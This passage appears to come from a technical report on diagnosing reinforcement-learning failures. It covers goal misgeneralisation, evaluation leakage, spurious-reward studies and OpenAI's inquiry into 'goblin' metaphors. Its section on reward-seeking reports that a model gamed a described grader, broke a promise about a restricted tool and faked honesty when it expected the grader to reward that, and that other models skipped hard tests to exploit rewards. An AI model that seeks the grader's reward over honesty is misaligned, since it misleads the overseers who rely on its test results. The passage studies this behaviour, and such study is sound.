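Even an agent that can't see the coin will bump into it sometimes, so a control is useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. The agents scored almost the same, which suggests that they had been collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so their agents may have been slightly attracted to it.

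The agents might also have learned to head for the wall rather than run to the end, since the wall had always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, as expected if it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

However, the critic's estimates of future reward were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of the coin made no significant difference to them. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have named the wall. The component values from reward decomposition are also learned estimates, so they could mislead in the same way.

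Further training runs confirmed that the reward was adequate. With the reward unchanged, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation so that it applies to any learning system. It occurs when three things are true in the test setting:

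- the model is capable of the intended goal
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal

"Capable" means the model would need little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. "Consistent" means an observer can view the behaviour as performing the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. To check whether a failing policy is still capable, one could fine-tune it briefly in the new conditions. Quick recovery would mean it still had the skill.

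One agent can fail in both ways. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, which is goal misgeneralisation, and did far worse than a random policy. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map.

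Langosco and colleagues tried to make this distinction measurable. Their test compares two explanations of a path through a grid. One is that the path comes from an "agent" trying to reach some square, and the other is that it comes from a "device" that reacts to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule. If the two are equally likely at the outset, then

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

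The researchers scripted paths of each kind on a 20-by-20 grid. Efficient paths to the goal's old position scored 0.9999, as did paths to its correct position. Paths from a policy that had memorised one route, and wandered when it started elsewhere, scored 0.07. A high score with low reward therefore indicates a wrong goal. The calculation must consider every possible goal, which quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

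Hadshar (2023) argues in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that the two kinds of failure are often hard to separate outside such examples. One medical system learned to classify skin lesions as malignant when the photograph included a ruler. It had arguably learned the wrong goal, detecting rulers, and pursued it competently. But it was also bad at detecting cancer, which looks like a lack of skill. Hadshar adds that behaviour can't show what goal a system has learned, or whether it has one, and that the published examples come from demonstrations rather than systems in use.

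The objection doesn't matter much for diagnosis. Whichever label applies, adding and removing rulers would show that the classifier depends on them, and the natural repair is to train it on photographs in which rulers don't predict the correct class. The label matters more for predicting harm, because an agent that has lost its skill usually achieves little, while one that competently follows the wrong partner keeps collecting penalties.

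Telling a wrong goal from a faulty reward can be just as hard when the training data is not public. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so it learned to be informative in every case. But OpenAI had told the people who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so the training signal may have favoured the harmful answer. Perturbing the model can't show which explanation is right, but data on how those people rated answers to harmful questions could.

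### When training rarely tests the difference

In the main CoinRun experiment, no training level separated the coin from the end of the level, so nothing discouraged the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such levels need to be. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls short on the true goal by more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

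Their first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, training could accept a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal in deployment and loses more than βC there. For example, if 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, ignoring the true goal in all of them lowers the average return by at most 0.01. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.5. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not give a probability.

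This blurs the boundary with optimisation failure. If α is zero, a policy with the wrong goal can be optimal in training. If α is small but positive, a slightly better policy exists, so strictly speaking training failed to find it. An investigator could easily miss a shortfall of 0.01 in a noisy reward curve.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mix, agents pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the mix in two of the mazes and about 1 percent in the third. The 2 percent that fixed CoinRun therefore can't be relied on to work for other tasks.

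They compared this with training that concentrates on levels with high regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − return of the current policy

A policy that ignores the true goal has high regret in distinguishing levels, so an adversary that looks for high regret will keep choosing those levels. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method tested produced correct behaviour when only 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three mazes even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it relied on an exact solver to find the best possible return. When the same method estimated that return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training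 in a maze with keys and chests.

Searching for conditions with high regret could also help to diagnose a frozen policy, because it finds where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Lost skill raises regret too, so someone would still have to look at what the policy does in those conditions. The search also needs a reward that is correct in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but it may not be true of real rewards.

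In a good example of changing only one thing, their own tests put trained mice in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point and moved only the cheese. Plotting the score for each cheese position shows where a policy goes to the cheese. Policies from the stronger methods, or from training with more distinguishing levels, found the cheese in more positions.

### Goals left over from earlier training

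The reward that explains a behaviour may not be the most recent one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each on a second object, for 108 agents in all. They froze these agents and had them choose between two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. A choice between a red ring and a blue cross, for example, shows whether an agent trained on red crosses favours colour or shape.

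Nothing in training required these choices to make sense, but mostly they did. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, in the way that chess ratings work:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A leads by 200 points, the agent chooses it about 76 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers all of the study's nearly 300 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object.

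Features of the first goal kept their appeal after the second stage of training, even when the second reward no longer paid for them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. They measured its errors by the divergence between predicted and actual choices, where lower is better:

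| What the model takes into account | Error |
|---|---|
| Both stages, in order | 0.151 |
| Both stages, ignoring order | 0.153 |
| Only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Nothing (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 |

The order of the stages adds little on average, but the earlier stage clearly matters. An investigator who removed each term of the latest reward in turn might therefore find that none of them caused a behaviour, because an earlier stage had produced it. Language models usually go through several stages of training, but this study covers only small mazes, one type of network, and one run per training history.

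Shape generally had more influence than colour on these agents. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in their own maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. The two studies used different networks and images, so it seems unsafe to assume which feature a policy follows without testing it.

### A checklist of changes

To find out what a policy depends on, an investigator needs a list of things to change. The five components in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* can serve as that list, and most of them match an experiment described above.

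| Component | Example of a change | Effect on a frozen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Move the coin | Runs past it to the end of the level |
| Response of the world to actions | Make the end wall permeable | Goes through the wall |
| Observations | Turn the image upside down | Gets stuck |
| Reward | Pay for a different object | None, unless the policy receives its reward as an input |
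| Implementation of the policy | Round the network's numbers | Depends on how much the rounding changes its actions |

The reward row is easy to misread because changing the reward immediately changes a frozen policy's score, but doesn't change its actions unless the policy can observe the reward. If the score falls while the recorded behaviour stays identical, the drop comes from the change in scoring.

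The taxonomy draws on published benchmarks and on grid experiments with three learning algorithms, which showed that the effect of a change depends on which component changes. No method was best under every change. An agent that copes with a new starting position may therefore still fail when its camera moves. None of the studies the paper compared tested a change to the observations or to the policy's implementation. The agents in the grid experiments kept learning after the change, so the results combine the immediate fall in performance, which is the only part that applies to a frozen policy, with later recovery.

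All of this evidence comes from changes that experimenters made themselves. The paper calls it an open problem to work backwards from a drop in performance to the component that changed. An investigator can still return the components to their training conditions one at a time and see which one restores performance. If two changes each do damage, reversing only one may not be enough.

Running a policy for longer is another change of conditions, although it doesn't fit neatly under any of the five components. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid where apples earn points, monsters cost points, and shields destroy monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, which left less time for apples. The rules hadn't changed, but by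 destroying the monsters the agents had put themselves in a situation they had rarely encountered in training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model's behaviour may depend on how it believes someone will score its answer. OpenAI researchers asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

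*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers change its behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, considered simpler measurements unreliable because a model may distrust claims in its prompt and can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it.

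Contrastive SDF changes the belief by further training. SDF (synthetic document finetuning) trains a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks written as though some claim were true. If the documents state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model starts using more of them, it might be trying to please the grader. But it might also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or it might use them more just because the documents mentioned them.

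To separate these explanations, the researchers train two copies of the model on opposite facts. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature f and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. Then

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the authority opposes it − rate of f when the authority prefers f and the grader opposes it

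If the two copies use comprehensions in 70 and 25 percent of their answers, the gap is 45 percentage points. If both sets of documents merely make comprehensions more familiar, both rates rise and the gap stays near zero. A negative gap means that the model follows the authority over the grader. A model that gave equal weight to the grader and the authority would also score zero, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the grader.

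The policy does not strictly stay fixed here, because the extra training changes both copies. The experiment makes the same kind of change to each copy and reverses only the facts. Like the maze experiments, it sets two possible influences against each other.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

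The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. What the copies had been taught had little effect on their honesty at the early checkpoint but a large effect at the late one. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same result. A good score on an honesty test may therefore mean only that the model expects the grader to reward honesty.

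Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 was, so Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority that each version had been trained to favour. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. On comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the exploiting version. The other model, a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood judged to have learned exploitation less thoroughly, changed far less.

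The gap started at 33, so a positive gap is not by itself a sign of exploitation, and each model needs its own baseline. The checks used only coding style, so they support the honesty results less directly.

Reward-seeking and reward exploitation can occur separately. A model may exploit its reward without reasoning about a grader, for example through a narrow habit of marking difficult software tests to be skipped. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues expect models with sophisticated and varied exploits to be reward-seekers more often, so they used such models as a check.

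The repair depends on whether the model has learned a narrow habit or has learned to seek reward. Closing the loophole and retraining may be enough to remove a narrow habit. Penalising a reward-seeking model for the same behaviour may only teach it to avoid that behaviour under the current grader, and the behaviour could return when the model's inputs suggest that the grading has changed or stopped.

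## Retesting on material the policy cannot have seen

Moving the coin in CoinRun showed what the agents had learned, but their scores on the original levels were still accurate for those levels. With evaluation leakage, the original score is wrong. The basic check is to test the same policy on the same type of task, using items that neither the policy nor its developers have seen. A policy that learned the task should do about as well on the new items, so a clear drop suggests that the old score was too high.

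The new items may also be harder. Testing a second model that has seen neither set gives a rough correction:

estimated leakage = (suspect's old score − its new score) − (second model's old score − its new score)

If the suspect model falls from 80 to 60 percent and the second model from 50 to 42, the estimate is 20 minus 8, or 12 points. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when their original scores are so far apart.

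### Four routes

| Route | What raises the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | The policy recalls answers | Write or generate new items |
| Test used to choose a checkpoint or tune the reward | Developers keep whatever happened to score well | Choose on separate validation items and run the test once, at the end |
| Same judge in training and testing | The test repeats the judge's errors | Have people or an unrelated judge score the same answers |
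| Answers within reach during the task | The policy looks them up | Remove access and repeat the task |

None of these routes requires a difference between training and use, so leakage can occur without distribution shift. Leakage may or may not involve exploitation. For example, a policy that recalls a leaked answer gives the right answer, and the reward that trained it may have no flaw.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score also inflates that score without any misbehaviour by the policy. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50 percent. On a 500-question test, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best of 20 independent scores will be about 4 points too high on average. With 30 questions, the excess is about 17 points. Checkpoints from one run tend to get the same questions right, so the real excess is usually smaller.

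When the same judge is used for training and testing, exploitation and leakage occur together. The policy learns to exploit the judge, and the test can't detect it. New questions don't help if the same judge marks them, as the training judge's rising score in *Rubric Dropout* showed.

Looking up an answer counts as exploitation during training and as leakage in the final test. Removing access to the answers also changes the agent's working conditions, which could lower scores for other reasons. Checking whether scores fall mainly on tasks where the transcripts show the agent opening the answer helps separate these effects.

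### Agent and coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, explains that the company dropped the benchmark because models had trained on its solutions and many of its tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI audited 27.6 percent of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 percent of those. The problems with flawed tests make up at least 16 percent of the benchmark, while the best score, 80.9 percent, left only 19 percent unsolved.

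Flawed tests lower the benchmark score, while leaked solutions raise it. A model that has memorized the official fix may also pass a flawed test that would reject an equally good fix the model worked out itself, so further gains on the benchmark could come partly from memory.

Some newer benchmarks generate their test items. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests how well models manage the stock of one product, builds its scenarios from random seeds, so they can't have been in current models' training text. But the seeds are public, so a developer could recreate the scenarios and train on them. New seeds would be safer for testing later models.

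Keeping test tasks separate from those used to improve a policy or choose a checkpoint guards against leakage. *Harness-R1* (2026) uses 5,190 online shopping tasks for reinforcement learning, another 100 for choosing checkpoints and another 500 for the final test. *Grid-Mind* (2026), on an agent for electricity networks, uses one set of prompts to improve the agent and another to report results. An automated check found no user message that appeared in both sets, but it looked only for identical text, so it would miss a reworded question.

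### A reward with no information

The most closely studied dispute about leakage began with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Spurious Rewards* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one collection of maths problems and tested it on another, MATH-500. The model scored 49.4 percent before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
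| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models seldom gained from the random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. (OLMo is a family of models with public training data.)

A random reward works as a placebo. The run has the same problems, algorithm and starting model as the real one, but its reward contains no information about which answers are correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are too. On average, the random reward therefore favours neither right answers nor wrong ones, and when it helps, the reason isn't that most of the answers it rewarded were right.

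The placebo produced 74 percent of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Someone who had seen only the 29.1 points would have given the reward far too much credit. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends placebo runs as diagnostic controls. The wrong-answer reward is a poorer placebo because some wrong labels are close to the truth, and the model has to produce a readable answer to match one.

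On the 2024 edition of AIME, the mathematics competition, correct rewards raised the score by 15.3 points and random rewards raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 edition, which came out after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this pattern from leakage, but each edition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

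### Testing for memorised questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame leaked test items. They gave models the first 60 percent of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
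| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen gave the correct final answer 53.6 percent of the time when shown only part of each MATH-500 question, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen scored 2.0 percent and Llama 1.0 percent. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from random rewards came from memory. The test could also fail to detect that a model had seen a reworded question or only its solution.

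Wu and colleagues therefore needed problems that Qwen could not have seen. Their generator, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into sums of 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, and a reward for exact matches would almost never pay out. For an answer a and a correct value b, they used

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

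with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. Answering 8,586.5 when the correct value is 8,586 earns about 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step sums. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best score among 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong-answer rewards gave small, unstable gains that disappeared as the sums got longer, and reversing the correct reward made performance collapse. They conclude that Qwen's strength at maths can't explain the MATH-500 result, because a strong model should have gained from faulty rewards here too.

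The argument is good but incomplete, because long sums differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. A habit that helps with a geometry question may not help at all with ten steps of arithmetic, even if the model has memorised neither.

### Format and the starting score

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one, and found that most reported lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings and more reliable answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

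The Qwen model is sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the random-reward experiment, reports that one irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues also found that the model did much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. Fresh questions alone won't reveal this flaw in the comparison, so the untrained model also needs to be tested with a prompt it handles well.

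### Code writing and the clip

Shao and colleagues offer another explanation, that training strengthens habits the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers, although it had no means of running it. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time and the others 28.0 percent. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6 percent. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that would have lifted the overall score to

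0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5 percent

which is a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of the 21.4.

Direct tests support part of this account. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4 percent with no training. When the researchers withheld reward from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping. The wrong-answer reward still helped just as much on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

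A random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer uses code, so something else must strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clip, which typically limits changes in a token's probability to 20 percent per update. Under random rewards, the clip on average slightly raises the probability of tokens that have fallen past the lower limit and slightly lowers that of tokens that have risen past the upper one. A token with probability 0.85 can't rise by 20 percent, because that would take it to 1.02. The clip can therefore only push it upwards, so likely tokens tend to become likelier. Wu and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain how training retrieves memorised answers, which are also likely from the start.

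Experiments on clipping have produced conflicting results. In Shao and colleagues' main comparison, the score rose with clipping but did not rise within 650 steps without it, though scores in other runs without clipping rose or fell by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that removing the clip often improved the score and keeping it could lower it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times larger than the clip's contribution. But that ratio compares typical sizes. Under random rewards, the ordinary signal averages out to zero, while a small but consistent contribution accumulates. Their runs without clipping are therefore better evidence against Shao and colleagues than their calculation is.

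### Does a stronger model gain more?

Peter Chen's team attribute the gains to the strength of the model. They measure the "damage" from random rewards as the credit that correct answers lose compared with a perfect reward. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, the average damage is

c(G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so its value doesn't simply shrink as models get stronger. It also equals the credit that a perfect reward would have assigned. Random rewards therefore give correct answers no net credit on average, however strong the model is. This can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

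Peter Chen and colleagues also used random rewards without clipping to train a distilled Llama model, one that had learned from a stronger model's outputs. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen maths model, whose training data may also have included the test, gained much less. They conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains. But their paper notes signs of contamination in both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher, so a clean benchmark would have been a better test.

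### Looking for memory inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization in the Qwen model after training with spurious rewards. During training on wrong answers, the MATH-500 answers became more probable under the model, while the full text of questions and answers became less probable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less probable. They traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 and found that later layers adapted to the signal.

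To test this, they restored part of those three layers to its state before training. Accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98 to 86 percent, while accuracy on the subset of LiveMathBench they used stayed at 70 percent. A more selective intervention damped the circuit only when a detector flagged a question as likely to trigger it. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to answer, the detector flagged 79, and damping made the model fail 19. On four newer benchmarks, the detector flagged 3 of 330 questions, and the total number of correct answers changed by one.

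The circuit seems to matter, but these results don't show that most of the gain came from memory. Of the 128 new successes, 109 remained after the damping, though a stronger intervention might have removed more. Yan and colleagues also classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but better formatting or more code would produce the same pattern. The untrained model scored 78 percent on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions in the layer experiment, so many of its original failures may have depended on the prompt or on chance. Minerva Math, their other contaminated benchmark, showed almost no memorisation in Wu and colleagues' partial-question test.

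### Random rewards on fresh problems

Training can strengthen a policy's existing tendencies to recall leaked answers, write code or format its answers well, so all three explanations may be partly true. But they imply different results on new problems. If the gains depend on recalling leaked answers, they should disappear there, as they did on RandomCalculation.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from the end of its main pretraining and from the start of the next stage, which used more maths and other selected data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

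| Source of the answers | Learner | Starting score | Average gain, in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Peter Chen's account would require that it did. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a slightly later checkpoint's score rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent. With random tokens alone, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Neither version contained a problem that the model could solve or remember during training.

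Random rewards can therefore produce a gain without leaked test items, even if leaked items account for much of the gain on MATH-500. The highest scores are the best of 16 or 32 runs, chosen by test accuracy. They show that this training can produce a policy that scores this well, but a developer without the answers wouldn't know which run to keep. The averages are a better guide to what a single run would achieve.

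*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic reward checkers, still describes the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. Whatever the cause, a gain under a placebo reward shows that a rising score doesn't validate the real reward. Showing that the test leaked requires separate evidence, such as the partial-question test.

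### Training on the test set deliberately

New problems can still be of a familiar type, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much an ordinary test set reveals when the training set resembles it. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then scored both on the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

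OPG = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

With GRPO, the gap was close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
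| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

Zihan Chen's team conclude that testing on unseen questions is no longer a very informative measure of how well models trained on a reward signal generalise. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, gave a gap of 34.58 percent on MATH. The contrast between the two methods is weaker than it looks, since fine-tuning on the test set scored 64.2 percent, below the model's 68.8 percent before fine-tuning.

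A small gap could also mean that the model learned everything the test requires from the training set, or that it had seen both sets before. Zihan Chen and colleagues reject leakage in the original model because training improved its score, but the random-reward experiments show that a contaminated model can improve a great deal. Small gaps for a Llama model and in other subjects are better evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation.

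Part of a model's gain on a benchmark may come from learning the benchmark's style. Training on only 10 percent of the MATH training set brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 73.6 percent. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives models practice on the test questions, without the answers, before comparing them. It also split MATH-500 in half at random, and scores on the practised and unpractised halves were almost the same. The practice seems to have taught the type of task more than the particular questions.

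Zihan Chen's team then used three stress tests to look for weaknesses the ordinary test set had missed. Models trained on easy maths problems had nearly the same average score as those trained on hard problems, but they did badly on hard problems, while the other models handled both. In another test, the team trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of 80 that were progressively less similar in meaning to the training problems. The larger model beat its untrained version by 7.25 points on the closest group but trailed it by 2.5 points, or two problems, on the furthest. Such a drop under distribution shift can occur even when the original score is accurate.

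The last test changed a mathematical rule, such as the order of operations, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the new rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for the larger model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for the smaller. Reviewers judged about 95 percent of a sample of the altered problems solvable, so faulty questions explain little of the fall. The models may have been repeating a familiar procedure, as the researchers argue. But the comparison doesn't include the models before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training caused the habit.

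## Case reports from deployed language models

Companies sometimes discover a fault only after millions of people have started using a model. By then the model has been through several stages of training with many rewards, and retraining it to test each possible cause is expensive. Investigators therefore usually work backwards from production records and training logs.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

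OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an inquiry into its models' persistent habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first measured the habit after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the creatures in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed until it saw a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

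The investigators began by finding out where the goblins were. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Compared with the rest of ChatGPT, a Nerdy response therefore contained on average

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

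times as many goblins. OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly, which is convincing. But the concentration doesn't implicate a reward, because the instructions themselves invite whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more about fantasy games.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the other reward signals, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of datasets. Questions about fantasy can't explain the result, because the answers being compared were for the same task.

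The strength of the 76.2 percent figure as evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce this figure, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset were independent and equally likely to favour the creatures or not, 16 or more of the 21 would favour them about 1.3 percent of the time. That is fairly good evidence that the reward favours the creatures, though somewhat weaker because OpenAI picked out this signal after looking at several. The figure also counts a tiny difference in reward the same as a large one.

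The reward may have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to mention goblins more often. OpenAI could have tested this without any training by replacing each mention of a goblin with an ordinary noun and scoring the answer again. Rewarding playfulness would still have made goblins more common, but the fix would be different. Bogdanovici, who criticised the inquiry on a personal blog, expects a model that stops mentioning goblins to develop another stylistic marker.

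A feature can spread even when the reward slightly disfavours it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that half of the stylistic features examined in a model trained on moral dilemmas had a significant association with the reward. Of these, 82 percent shifted in the rewarded direction during training. But bullet points became more common despite a slightly negative association, so comparing scores is a useful but imperfect way to explain why a habit spread.

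OpenAI then tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose even among answers that all had the prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the increase. They rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it, although OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt was present. The company concluded that the behavior had transferred from Nerdy training to ordinary answers.

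This is the weakest inference so far, because another reward or a batch of training data that favoured creatures everywhere would also raise both rates together. Training two copies from the same checkpoint, only one of them with the Nerdy reward, would distinguish these explanations. Rises of equal proportion can also differ greatly in size. The rate triples whether it goes from 1 to 3 mentions per 100 answers or from 1 to 3 per 10,000, and OpenAI published no absolute rates.

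### Removing the reward

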